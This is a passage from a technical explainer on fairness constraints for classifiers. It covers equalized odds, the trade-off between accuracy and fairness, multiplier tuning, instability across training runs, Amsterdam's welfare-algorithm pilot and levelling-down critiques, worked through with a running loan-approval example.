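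If the TPRs may differ by 10 points, the lender can reject about 47 of the 300 younger applicants with short records. Accuracy rises only slightly, to 65.6%, because the classifier is still nearly constant.

The loss of accuracy can be larger. The proof includes a procedure for generating more cases. In one, a minority makes up about 23% of the population. Somewhat more than half of its members have a 27% chance of a positive outcome and the rest have an 86% chance, while everyone in the majority has an 89% chance. The best unconstrained classifier is right 87% of the time. Under equal opportunity, the best classifier again accepts everyone and is right 81% of the time.

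Both examples have the same structure. Everyone in the favored group is more likely than not to repay, so maximizing accuracy alone gives that group a TPR of 100%. The other group can match this only if the lender accepts all of its qualified members, but the features can't separate them from the unqualified ones. Lowering the favored group's TPR instead would add many errors, because that group has so many qualified people.

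The result holds only when outcomes are uncertain given the features, because otherwise a perfect classifier would satisfy equal opportunity. The theorem shows that bad distributions exist, but not that they are common. The extended version, *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (2024), gives the conditions under which equal opportunity is compatible with non-trivial accuracy. Real data can come close to the bad case for one group. Pinzón and colleagues cite earlier work by Corbett-Davies and Goel on COMPAS, in which requiring FPRs to be both low and equal forced almost random decisions about Black defendants.

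For exact equalized odds, a trainer can check for trivial accuracy using two ratios. If p is the share of cases that are truly positive, a classifier is more accurate than rejecting everyone when TPR/FPR is above (1 − p)/p, and more accurate than accepting everyone when (1 − FPR)/FNR is above p/(1 − p). The lender needs ratios above about 1.9 and 0.5, which are easy to reach.

The first condition is very hard to meet when positives are rare. In the bank data used to test FairGBM, about 1% of applications were fraudulent, so TPR would have to be 99 times FPR. FairGBM caught 66% of fraud at an FPR of about 5%, a ratio of 13. Its accuracy would be 94.7%, lower than the 99% of a predictor that never flags anyone. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) notes that when one class is rare, maximizing accuracy alone, without fairness limits,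 can produce a model that always predicts the other class. In these cases the problem is the objective, which needs a larger penalty on missed positives or a ceiling on FNR.

### Classifiers that may not randomize

Tang and Zhang examine when a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer for the same input, can satisfy equalized odds. They assume that group and outcome are related. Their theorem gives two conditions, which together are necessary and sufficient:

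- The classifier gives each label to at least some people in every group.
- Among people with the same true outcome, the feature values that lead to a given label cover the same share of every group.

The second condition is restrictive because a deterministic classifier must give everyone with the same features the same decision. In the example with 800 applicants, the possible TPRs are 0%, 36%, 64% and 100% for younger people and 0%, 48%, 52% and 100% for older people. Only 0% and 100% appear in both lists, so a deterministic lender can equalize the TPRs only by accepting all 800 applicants or rejecting them all. With many detailed features, the possible rates lie close together, so a deterministic classifier can usually match the TPRs within a small tolerance, though exact equality would still be a coincidence.

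Tang and Zhang prove that, under mild assumptions, randomization can always turn a non-trivial classifier into one that satisfies equalized odds and is still non-trivial. This is compatible with the result of Pinzón and colleagues because Tang and Zhang call a predictor non-trivial if it depends on its input, even if it is no more accurate than a constant. Among the 800 applicants, for example, the lender could accept older people with long records, reject older people with short ones, and randomize among younger people so that their rates match. Both groups would then have an FPR of 44% and a TPR of 52%. This classifier uses its input and satisfies equalized odds, but it is right only 53% of the time.

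### Signs of collapse in published results

*Proxy Fairness* (2018) summarizes many experiments with adjusted cut-offs or constrained training on real-world tasks. In the worst cases, only degenerate classifiers, such as a random one, met the fairness goals. The paper gives no figures for these cases, but a more recent table seems to contain two examples of collapse.

Asiaee and Aryan compared FairProj with exponentiated gradient under an equal-opportunity limit with a tolerance of 0.05. Over ten random splits of the data, exponentiated gradient was 76.1% accurate on the Adult income data and 70.0% accurate on the German credit data. On both datasets, the true positive rate (TPR) gap was zero, and the standard deviations of accuracy and gap were zero to three decimal places.

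Those accuracies equal the larger class's share of each dataset. In the Adult data, 76.1% of the 48,842 people earn $50,000 or less, and in the German data 700 of the 1,000 people are good credit risks. A classifier that gave everyone the majority label would have exactly these accuracies and no gap. The lack of variation also suggests a constant predictor, which would show none as long as every split kept the same proportion of each class, as is common. By comparison, AdaBoost's accuracy varied by 2.6 points on the German test sets, which had only 200 people each.

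This conclusion is an inference from Asiaee and Aryan's table, though the numbers would be hard to explain otherwise. Asiaee and Aryan themselves write only that exponentiated gradient can achieve smaller gaps but may reduce accuracy more. On COMPAS, the same method had an accuracy of 58.6% and a gap of 5.0 points, so it did not collapse there.

The fairness limit may not be the cause. Asiaee and Aryan used one-question trees for boosting but don't clearly state which learner they used for exponentiated gradient. If it was also a one-question tree, the classifier may have been constant from the start. Such a tree divides people into two sets, and if most people in both sets earn under $50,000, it predicts a low income for everyone. The gap is then zero in the first round, no limit is broken, and the algorithm changes nothing. Boubekraoui and colleagues' rerun supports this explanation. With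 logistic regression as the learner, exponentiated gradient kept an accuracy of 82.2% on the Adult data under full equalized odds.

### How to choose the limits

A trainer can start with an ordinary model, plot each group's ROC curve on data not used for training, and make a table like the lender's. The weakest group's curve shows which pairs of false positive and false negative limits are realistic. If none of those pairs is acceptable, changing the multipliers won't help, and the lender needs better data or features for that group.

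The curves have sampling error, so the ceilings need some slack. With an FPR ceiling of 20%, Group B's lowest possible FNR is about 24%, only 1 point below a 25% ceiling. Measured on 200 qualified people, that FNR has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so the same pair of ceilings could easily be attainable in one sample but not in the next.

Gap tolerances have the same problem. The lender's FNR gap of 20 points has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so a 2-point tolerance would mostly respond to noise. To reduce the margin to 2 points, the lender would need about 15 times as many qualified applicants, including roughly 2,900 in Group B.

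The slack that Agarwal and colleagues' theory adds to each limit follows a formula. For the rate of group g among people with outcome y, it is proportional to

1/√(number in group g with outcome y) + 1/√(number in all groups with outcome y).

This gives Group B's TPR about 1.3 times as much slack as Group A's TPR, and 1.7 times as much as Group B's FPR. The proportions are useful, but the amounts are too large to use. At the 95% level for each rate, the constant in the theorem is at least 3.5, which would loosen the limit on Group B's TPR by at least 38 percentage points. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used the same tolerance for every limit.

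Every set of results should also include the best constant predictor as a baseline. On the Adult data, AdaBoost's accuracy of 85.4% is 9.3 points above this baseline, while FairProj's accuracy at a tolerance of 0.25 is 5.0 points above it. The drop of about 4 points is therefore nearly half of AdaBoost's gain over the baseline. Measuring TPR − FPR in each group is an even simpler check, because the difference is zero for any predictor that ignores its input, whatever the base rates.

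Gap tolerances work best alongside FPR and FNR ceilings that sum to less than 1. An FPR ceiling of 20% and an FNR ceiling of 25% guarantee that TPR exceeds FPR by at least 55 points in every group, which a tolerance alone cannot do. They also limit the FPR gap to 20 points and the FNR gap to 25, and a tolerance can reduce these gaps further. If the limits can't be met, training with ceilings shows a persistent violation, while training on the same data with tolerances alone might produce a constant predictor with a perfect fairness score.

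### Relaxing the limits automatically

A trainer who doesn't know which limits are realistic can let the algorithm adjust them. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, add an amount u to each limit and charge a price h(u) for it, for example α times u². Relaxing a limit lowers the error but raises this price. The algorithm looks for the point where a little more relaxation would save exactly as much as it costs. A round here is one pass through a sample of the training data, followed by two adjustments:

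1. The model takes gradient steps on the loss plus the penalties, with the multipliers fixed.
2. Each u rises if its multiplier is higher than the current price of further relaxation, and falls if it is lower.
3. Each multiplier rises if the model exceeds the relaxed limit, and falls if the model is within it.

The multiplier can guide the relaxation because it measures how much each unit of tightening adds to the error. If the limits are impossible to meet, the multipliers rise until the relaxation is large enough for a solution to exist. For the lender's impossible ceilings of 10% and 25%, a high penalty on relaxation would give Group B ceilings of about 13.5% and 28.9%. These are close to what the capped multipliers produced, but the lender now has explicit new limits.

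The method also relaxes limits that were attainable. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026), which applies the same idea to a different training problem, shows that if relaxing a limit by u adds (β/2)u² to the objective, the optimal relaxation is u = λ/β. The method therefore loosens every limit with a positive multiplier λ. If the multiplier settles at 0.05, the limit loosens by 5 percentage points when β is 1 and by half a point when β is 10. The trainer has to choose β instead of guessing the right limits. If the added term is proportional to u instead of u², the method reverts to a fixed penalty on whatever exceeds the limit.

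Hounie and colleagues tested the method on federated learning, where many clients, such as hospitals or phones, train one model without sharing their data. The limits required each client's loss to be close to the average, which resembles a one-sided version of equal error rates. An earlier method handled difficult clients by clipping any multiplier above a fixed value. Hounie and colleagues ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared those with the same rank. The two rows for each set of images differ in how unbalanced the classes were.

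| Images | Ranks with higher accuracy than before | Largest gain, in points | Largest loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, imbalance 10 | 77% | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, imbalance 20 | 79% | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, imbalance 10 | 92% | 4.8 | 23.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, imbalance 20 | 94% | 2.6 | 19.4 |

Most clients gained a little, but a few lost a lot. The algorithm relaxed the limits most for clients with many examples of the rarer classes, because those limits were the hardest to meet. Hounie and colleagues intended this, and it may be reasonable when a few unusual clients are making results worse for everyone else. They also found that the strict limits led to larger violations on new data for some clients, so they did not always protect the clients they were meant for.

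Equalized odds raises a more serious problem, which these experiments did not test. The limit on Group B's FNR costs the lender most and would be relaxed first, even though Group B's high FNR was the reason for setting limits. An algorithm can report how far it would have to relax each limit, but someone accountable for the decisions should have to approve the change.

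## Whether the result holds across runs, samples and time

Even if the lender chooses limits that a useful classifier can meet, and a training run meets them, the classifier can still exceed them after a few more rounds of training or on a fresh sample of applicants. A run with a different random seed may meet the limits again but give loans to different people. The applicants may also change by the following year, and the classifier may then no longer meet the limits.

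### Why multipliers overshoot

Under the usual rule, a multiplier is in effect a running total of past violations. Because the model takes time to respond to it, the gap is still too wide when the multiplier first reaches the right value, so the multiplier keeps rising. By the time the gap is within the limit, the multiplier is too high, and it falls only while the gap stays within the limit.

Suppose the lender's FNR gap between the groups starts at 20 points and the tolerance is 10. Each 0.01 added to the multiplier lowers the gap the model eventually settles at by 1 point, so a multiplier of 0.10 would bring the gap down to the tolerance. In each optimizer iteration, the multiplier rises by 0.01 for every point the gap is above the tolerance, and the model then moves halfway to its new settling point.

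| Round | Multiplier, usual rule | FNR gap, usual rule | Multiplier, PI rule | FNR gap, PI rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 15.0 points | 0.10 | 15.0 points |
| 2 | 0.15 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 7.5 | 0.10 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 7.5 | 0.10 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 8.8 | 0.10 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 10.2 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 10.6 | 0.10 | 10.1 |

The usual rule finds the right multiplier in the first round, goes past it, pushes the gap well below the tolerance and then lets it rise above 10 points again. The last two columns use a remedy from Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*. A proportional-integral (PI) controller is a standard device in engineering for steering a machine toward a target. After the first round, it changes the multiplier by

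κᵢ × (excess now) + κₚ × (excess now − excess in the previous round).

The first term is the usual rule, and the second depends on whether the violation is growing or shrinking. In round 2 the excess has fallen from 10 points to 5, so the terms are +0.05 and −0.05 and the multiplier doesn't change. The values in this example cancel exactly, which wouldn't happen with a real network. With a larger κₚ, the multiplier would start to fall while the model was still over the limit.

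Momentum, which most neural network training programs use, makes the problem worse. It repeats part of the previous step, and Sohrabi and colleagues prove that this amounts to a negative κₚ. The multiplier then rises faster when the violation is shrinking than when it is growing. A simpler remedy resets a multiplier to zero as soon as the model meets the limit, but one lucky sample can trigger the reset when measurements are noisy.

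The clearest results come from a task without fairness limits, in which each layer of an image classifier could keep at most 30% of its connections. The usual rule left the layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below that limit, which wasted capacity. The PI rule left them between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 points above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%.

The benefit was smaller in the fairness test, which required equal selection rates across ten groups in the Adult data. Without constraints, the largest violation was 20 points. Both rules reduced it to about 1.7 points, but the PI rule did so sooner and with higher training accuracy (92.4% against 89%).

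The PI rule also amplifies noise, because it reacts to the change between two measurements. Sohrabi and colleagues had to average past measurements to keep the multipliers stable, even though they measured the violations on the whole training set. Stability would be even harder to achieve with error rates measured on small groups. A batch of 512 of the lender's applicants contains about 51 qualified members of Group B, so the FNR measured on them has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

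To measure how much results vary from run to run, Kliachkin and colleagues trained a small neural network ten times with each of several methods, using income data on 17,917 people in Oklahoma. They limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. The separation score in the table combines the groups' differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, and is zero under equalized odds.

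| Method | Separation score on new data (± standard deviation) | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.155 ± 0.015 | 20.9% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.114 ± 0.014 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.108 ± 0.018 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.123 ± 0.059 | 23.9% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.168 ± 0.036 | 21.2% |

The two augmented Lagrangian methods combine multipliers with a penalty on the squared violation, and the smoothed version also pulls the model toward a slow average of its own past parameters. Stochastic Ghost computes each step from random batches of random size and gives the rare large batches a heavy weight, so single steps can be erratic. Its average score is better than the unconstrained model's, but a run one standard deviation above the average would score 0.182, which is worse than the unconstrained model, so a trainer who ran it once could conclude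 either that it helps or that it hurts.

The switching method has no multipliers and instead reduces the violation when the estimated excess is above a small tolerance, and the loss otherwise. It kept the groups' losses closest together but had the worst separation score, so equal average losses are a poor substitute for equal error rates.

### From the training sample to new applicants

A 2-point tolerance is smaller than the sampling noise in the lender's data, since the standard error of Group B's FNR alone is √(0.4 × 0.6/200), or about 3.5 points. Even if a classifier had a true FNR of 30% in both groups, the measured gap would exceed 2 points in about 60% of new samples with 500 qualified people from Group A and 200 from Group B.

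Training adds a bias to this noise, because it picks a classifier that looks compliant on one particular sample, and a flexible model can memorize many of the people in it. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) deliberately trained an overly complex neural network on the COMPAS data. Without any constraint, the network exceeded the 5-point cap on TPR from the earlier COMPAS test by only 0.4 points on the training data, but by 4.6 points on new data. Multipliers computed from the training data would barely rise, because the violation there was so small.

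Their solution is to use one half of the data for the model's gradient steps and the other half to measure violations and set the multipliers. The second half influences the model only through a few multipliers, so the model has little room to memorize individuals in it. The resulting bound on the error in the measured violations depends on the number of limits and the amount of held-out data, not on the model's complexity. The bound is too loose to use for the lender, because with 1,000 applicants held out it would allow an error of more than 100 points.

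In experiments, Cotter and colleagues compared splitting the data with the ordinary approach of using all of it for both purposes, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table shows the largest excess over any limit on new data. A negative number means the classifier stayed below every limit.

| Task | Limit | Largest excess, all data → split (points) | Error, all data → split |
|---|---|---|---|
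| High-crime communities | Each group's FPR at most the overall FPR | 2.2 → −0.8 | 17.3% → 19.9% |
| COMPAS | Each group's TPR at most 5 points above the overall TPR | 3.8 → 0.4 | 35.3% → 37.8% |
| Adult income | Each group's selection rate at least 80% of the overall rate | 1.1 → 0.5 | 15.6% → 16.9% |
| Matching business listings | Several floors on TPR and a limit on an accuracy gap | 7.3 → 7.2 | 22.2% → 22.1% |

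Splitting helped on three tasks but raised error by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Part of that increase probably comes from training the model on half as many examples, which the comparison doesn't separate from the effect of stricter enforcement. On the business listings, both versions missed the limits even on the data used to set the multipliers, so poor generalization wasn't the main problem. In tests on artificial data, the split helped most with the largest networks, as one would expect if memorization were the cause.

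Splitting the data makes the estimates for small groups less precise. The lender would have about 100 qualified members of Group B for setting the multipliers, which would raise the standard error of the group's FNR to 4.9 points. The lender could instead train on all the data and aim for a tighter limit than it needs. Either way, it needs another sample to check the result. To be 95% confident that the true gap is below 10 points, it would have to measure a gap below about 4 points on a new sample as large as the original.

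### Who gets the loan

Two classifiers can have the same error rates in every group and still disagree about many individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and fairness constraints can increase it. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained ten random forests to predict the performance of US high school students, changing only the random seed. The ten models mostly agreed. After a fairness correction for equalized odds, they still had similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Their predictions were consistent for about half the students, but for 20% the prediction depended on the seed and was close to a coin flip.

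Long and colleagues use a classifier with a single cut-off to explain how adding a fairness constraint can leave more room for disagreement between classifiers. In their example, one cut-off has the lowest error without a constraint, but its average gap in TPR and FPR is 15 points. If the limit is 10 points, the cut-off has to move, and it can move up or down with exactly the same error and gap. People with scores between the two new cut-offs get a positive label from one classifier and a negative label from the other.

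They also prove that, if nothing restricts the form of the classifier, eight classifiers with the lender's error rate of 13.5% could each be equally accurate in both groups, yet every applicant would be misclassified by at least one of them. This is a constructed worst case for disagreement, and it concerns equal accuracy rather than equalized odds.

In a second experiment, the models predicted the exam results of 50,000 Brazilian students. The fairness corrections reduced the average gap from 28 points to 4, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With Agarwal and colleagues' method, the scores varied less between seeds than before for half the students and much more for the other half. Tightening the limit barely changed this pattern in the US data. Another correction method produced models that agreed on 90% of the Brazilian students, so not every method of equalizing error rates has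 this effect.

Long and colleagues measure disagreement as the standard deviation of a person's score across models, which may account for part of the measured increase. Corrected models tend to give scores near 0 or 1, so a change of label moves the score by almost 1. With ordinary models, the label can change when the score moves only from 0.49 to 0.51.

*When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) reports that the same problem affects individuals, because whether a correction changes someone's outcome can depend on the run. It argues that blindly picking one of the corrected models works against the aim of fairness. The sample of training data matters as well as the random seed. Long and colleagues describe work by Cooper and colleagues, who varied the data and combined the resulting models by bagging, which trains each model on a different random resample and pools their predictions.

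To reduce the effect of the random seed, Long and colleagues similarly recommend averaging the scores of many models. With 30 models in each average, disagreement on the Brazilian data fell to the level of the uncorrected forests, and 17 were enough on the US data. The gaps in error rates stayed small, although nothing guarantees this. Their theorem requires many more models, nearly 900, to ensure with 95% probability that two such averages give a person scores within 0.1 of each other. If each model takes 50 rounds of retraining, even an average of 30 takes 1,500 rounds.

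A randomized classifier adds another source of chance after training is over. Under the lender's mixture of 70% U and 30% W, the error rates of the two classifiers imply that they disagree about at least 130 of the 2,000 applicants:

- 50 qualified people in Group A
- 20 qualified people in Group B
- 60 unqualified people in Group B

The lender could fix each person's random number in advance, so that applying twice gives the same answer. But for these applicants the answer would still depend on that random number.

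### When the mix of applicants changes

Equalized odds protects the overall error rates against one kind of change in the population. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define a fair classifier as one whose behavior stays stable when the sizes of the groups change. If π is Group B's share of all qualified applicants, the lender's overall TPR is

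80% − π × 20 points.

At the current share of 200 out of 700, this gives 74.3%. If half the qualified applicants came from Group B, the same classifier would give 70%. Taturyan and colleagues prove that the overall TPR is the same for every π if and only if equal opportunity holds, and that the largest possible change equals the TPR gap. The same algebra works for FPR, so under equalized odds neither overall rate depends on the mix of groups.

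They use this to train classifiers for populations whose makeup isn't known in advance. Their method can limit how much the rate varies when π is random. For example, if every value of π were equally likely, the lender's 20-point gap would give the overall TPR a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

The result relies on the strong assumption that the mix of features stays the same among the qualified members of each group, and likewise among the unqualified members. Suppose the lender has achieved an FNR of 30% in both groups. In Group B, half of the qualified people have short credit records and an FNR of 40%, and the other half have long records and an FNR of 20%. If the share with short records rises to three quarters, Group B's FNR rises to 35% and a 5-point gap opens, even though the sizes of the groups haven't changed.

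### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

In Amsterdam, a fairness correction that worked in development failed in live use. The city had built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age. After a false positive, officials may demand bank statements from someone who has done nothing wrong, or visit their home.

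The city did not try to equalize FPR. As Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains, it chose the "false positive share", which divides the number of people the model wrongly flags by everyone in the group, while FPR divides it only by those who did nothing wrong. The choice matters when base rates differ. For the original model, the analysis gives these figures:

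| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged according to the city's measure, but 1.7 times as likely according to FPR. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others did not warrant investigation. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 14%, the FPRs would still have been about 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for the others.

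The correction also differed from constrained training because the city reweighted the data once, before training. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse for the rest. On test applications, this nearly eliminated the difference in false positive share between the two nationality groups, but the FPR gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Before the pilot, the city stated in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

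In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. (The dates were April to July according to the register, and June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.) The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding the applications that deserved attention.

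Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The training data came from people the city had already chosen to investigate, more than half of whom were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the wider population. This mismatch could explain why the model flagged too many people, which a higher cut-off would have fixed, but it doesn't directly explain why the bias changed direction. A plausible explanation is that the weights corrected for a bias that was larger in the training data than among the new applicants. Multipliers fixed after training could fail in the same way.

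Chance may also explain part of the reversal. If the model had wrongly flagged about 10% of each group in a sample of 800 men and 800 women, a relative difference of 22% would be about 2 points, only slightly more than the standard error of 1.5 points. The records are also imperfect, since the city couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test data when it reran the analysis for Lighthouse Reports.

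The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but the city stopped the pilot in November 2023. Applications went back to the caseworkers. According to the city's earlier tests, the caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

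## What the constraints cost, and who pays

Even if the lender's classifier achieves exact equalized odds, both in training and on new applicants, it will make more mistakes than before, and nearly all the extra mistakes will affect qualified people in Group A.

### The cost in the lender's case

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same FPR and TPR, and the best points that both can reach lie on Group B's curve, TPR = FPR^0.17. At an FPR of f, the classifier accepts 1,300f unqualified applicants and rejects 700 × (1 − f^0.17) qualified ones. The total number of errors is smallest when f is about 5.6%, where the FNR is 38.7%.

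Errors rise from 270 to 344, or from 13.5% to 17.2% of applicants. Group A's false negative rate nearly doubles, so the lender turns away 94 more qualified members of that group. Group B's rate falls from 40% to 38.7%, so the lender turns away three fewer of its qualified members.

Only about 25 of the 94 extra rejections come from a stricter cut-off. At an FPR of 5.6%, Group A's curve gives a TPR of 75%. To lower that to 61%, the lender has to disregard its score for some of Group A's applicants. This causes the remaining 69 rejections, which benefit no one in Group B.

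Closing the last few points of the gap between the groups' rates adds the most error. If the rates may differ by 10 points, separate cut-offs bring the error down to 14.1%, and at 5 points it is 14.9%. Cruz and Hardt explain this geometrically. Exact equality can force random decisions on every group but one, whereas a small tolerance may let each group stay on its own ROC curve.

### Levelling down

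Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to "levelling down", or closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. A hospital can flag more Black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point the extra false alarms become unacceptable, and if the FNRs still differ, the only way left to equalize them is to miss more cancers among white patients.

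An equality constraint can lower one group's rate without anyone intending it. A method that maximizes accuracy under such a constraint changes the least certain predictions in both groups, because those changes reduce accuracy least. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-off group's rate would mean overriding predictions that are probably right. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient on the Adult income data with a constraint on true positive rates, women's rate rose and men's fell. With a constraint on true negative rates, women's rate fell instead.

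Researchers usually report only the gap between groups, so published results often don't show whether it closed because one group's rates improved or because the other's got worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a review of computer vision methods in which most methods improved equal opportunity by lowering the average true positive rate of every group.

This kind of equality has legal precedent. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court let the closures stand.

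### Ceilings and the worst-off group

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with "minimum rate constraints", such as a TPR of at least 70% in every group. This is the same as capping each group's FNR at 30%, and lowering Group A's TPR does not help meet that cap.

If the common FPR and FNR of any classifier with equalized odds become ceilings, the most accurate classifier under those ceilings makes no more errors than the original, because the original also meets them. No group has a higher FPR or FNR either, so ceilings are preferable in general. The table applies this argument to the lender, using separate cut-offs. In the last two rows, Group A's decisions stay as they are now.

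| Rule | Error | Qualified people rejected, A / B | Unqualified people accepted, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current classifier | 13.5% | 100 / 80 | 50 / 40 |
| Exact equalized odds | 17.2% | 194 / 77 | 28 / 45 |
| Equalized odds within 10 points | 14.1% | 141 / 76 | 18 / 47 |
| Exact equal opportunity | 15.8% | 173 / 69 | 7 / 66 |
| FPR at most 5.6%, FNR at most 38.7% | 13.8% | 125 / 77 | 28 / 45 |
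| FNR at most 30% | 15.4% | 100 / 60 | 50 / 98 |
| FNR at most 20% | 20.3% | 100 / 40 | 50 / 215 |

Ceilings of 5.6% on the FPR and 38.7% on the FNR give Group B the same error rates as equalized odds, but reject 69 fewer qualified people in Group A. An FNR ceiling of 30% approves more of Group B's qualified members than equalized odds does, leaves Group A no worse off, and still produces fewer errors in total. The lender pays instead, because it makes more than twice as many bad loans in Group B. Lowering Group B's FNR to Group A's 20% is very expensive, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling up usually reduces accuracy more for a given gap between groups.

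Minimax fairness, a related proposal, minimizes the error of whichever group has the highest error. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) do this with another game in *Minimax Group Fairness*. In each round, the learner trains a classifier on weighted groups, and the algorithm then multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of its error times a step size. The final classifier is an even mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. With K groups, it comes within ε of the best possible worst-group error after ln K/(2ε²) rounds. For two groups and an ε of 1 point, that is about 3,500 rounds, compared with 3.5 billion in the bound for exponentiated gradient.

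A minimax solution minimizes the highest group error, so no group has a higher error than it would under a classifier that gives every group the same error. With three or more groups, there may be many minimax solutions that treat the groups other than the worst-off one very differently. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) therefore minimizes the highest group error first, then the second-highest, and so on.

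Minimax fairness applied to overall error would do almost nothing for the lender's applicants. Group A has the higher overall error, 15% against 12%, and its score leaves little room to reduce that error. The current classifier is therefore already close to the minimax solution, even though Group B's FNR is 40%. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, similarly notes that minimax solutions can be indistinguishable from ordinary error minimization unless the groups are defined by outcome as well as by a trait such as sex. If the lender instead minimizes the largest of its four group error rates, Group B's FPR and FNR are each about 22%, and total error is 18.7%.

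Minimizing the worst false negative rate alone is trivial, because accepting everyone makes it zero. Diana and colleagues instead set a ceiling on false positive and false negative rates, and use multipliers to minimize total error subject to that ceiling.

### The defense of equal rates

Some people think unequal error rates are wrong in themselves. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Kuppler and colleagues, who doubt that anyone could adequately justify an unequal distribution of prediction errors. On a strict version of this view, equalizing error rates justifies 69 otherwise pointless rejections in Group A. Few philosophers hold the strict version, since most egalitarians also care how well off people are.

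A more practical defense is that levelling down puts pressure on whoever can fix the problem. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, once suspended all marriage licenses until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. The suspension was temporary and was meant to extend the right to everyone. Hardt and colleagues similarly argue that equalized odds gives decision makers an incentive to collect better data. The incentive is substantial for the lender. If new data made the score as accurate for Group B as for Group A, the lender would make about 99 fewer errors under equalized odds, compared with about 40 fewer without the constraint.

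That seems to be the best argument for exact equality, but it works only if better data exist and the lender can get them. Until then, Group A's qualified applicants bear much of the burden of the pressure on the lender.

Levelling down can also be fair when a good is scarce and one group has an unearned advantage, because what that group gives up goes to the other. Equalized odds does not require such a transfer. In the lender's case, Group A receives 116 fewer loans and Group B about 8 more.

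Defenders can also point out that a ceiling on FNR alone shifts harm to whoever bears the extra false positives. Here that is the lender, but in a detention decision it would be the people wrongly held in custody. That is a good reason to limit both rates, but a ceiling on each can do this without requiring the rates to be equal across groups.

### Bounds on the accuracy of any fair classifier

The figures above come from one pair of curves. Zhong and Tandon, in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive a bound that applies to every classifier, given two groups and two outcomes. Let α be the share of positives in the population, ε the gap tolerance, and d the largest value of TPR − FPR that any classifier could reach within a group. (This d is the total variation distance between the group's positive and negative cases.) Then

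accuracy ≤ max(α, 1 − α) + the smaller of T(A) and T(B),

where T(A) = min(α, 1 − α) × d(A) + (Group B's share of the population) × ε, and T(B) swaps the two groups. With a tolerance of zero, only the smaller d matters.

For the lender, α is 0.35. If the score holds all the relevant information, d is about 0.70 for Group A and 0.577 for Group B, so accuracy under exact equalized odds can be at most 65% + 35% × 0.577, or 85.2%. The lender's best achievable accuracy is 82.8%. The bound is loose because the proof counts false positives as if unqualified applicants were as rare as qualified ones. It also weakens quickly as the tolerance grows. The companion bound for unconstrained classifiers is 88.6% for the lender, and above a tolerance of about 7 points the fairness bound is no lower than that.

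Zhong and Tandon estimated the upper bound on accuracy for race on the COMPAS, Adult and law school data, and three existing fair classifiers stayed below it. However, they estimated d with small neural networks, using a formula that can only underestimate it, so the true bound may be higher than their estimate.

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, look for the best accuracy that one type of model, such as a particular neural network, can reach at each level of unfairness. They describe a classifier by each group's true positive and true negative rates. Accuracy is a weighted sum of these four rates, and the violation of equalized odds is the sum of the gaps between the groups in each rate. They find the most accurate combination by solving a small convex problem. They assume that fairness constraints never raise accuracy, overall or within a group, above what ordinary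 training achieves.

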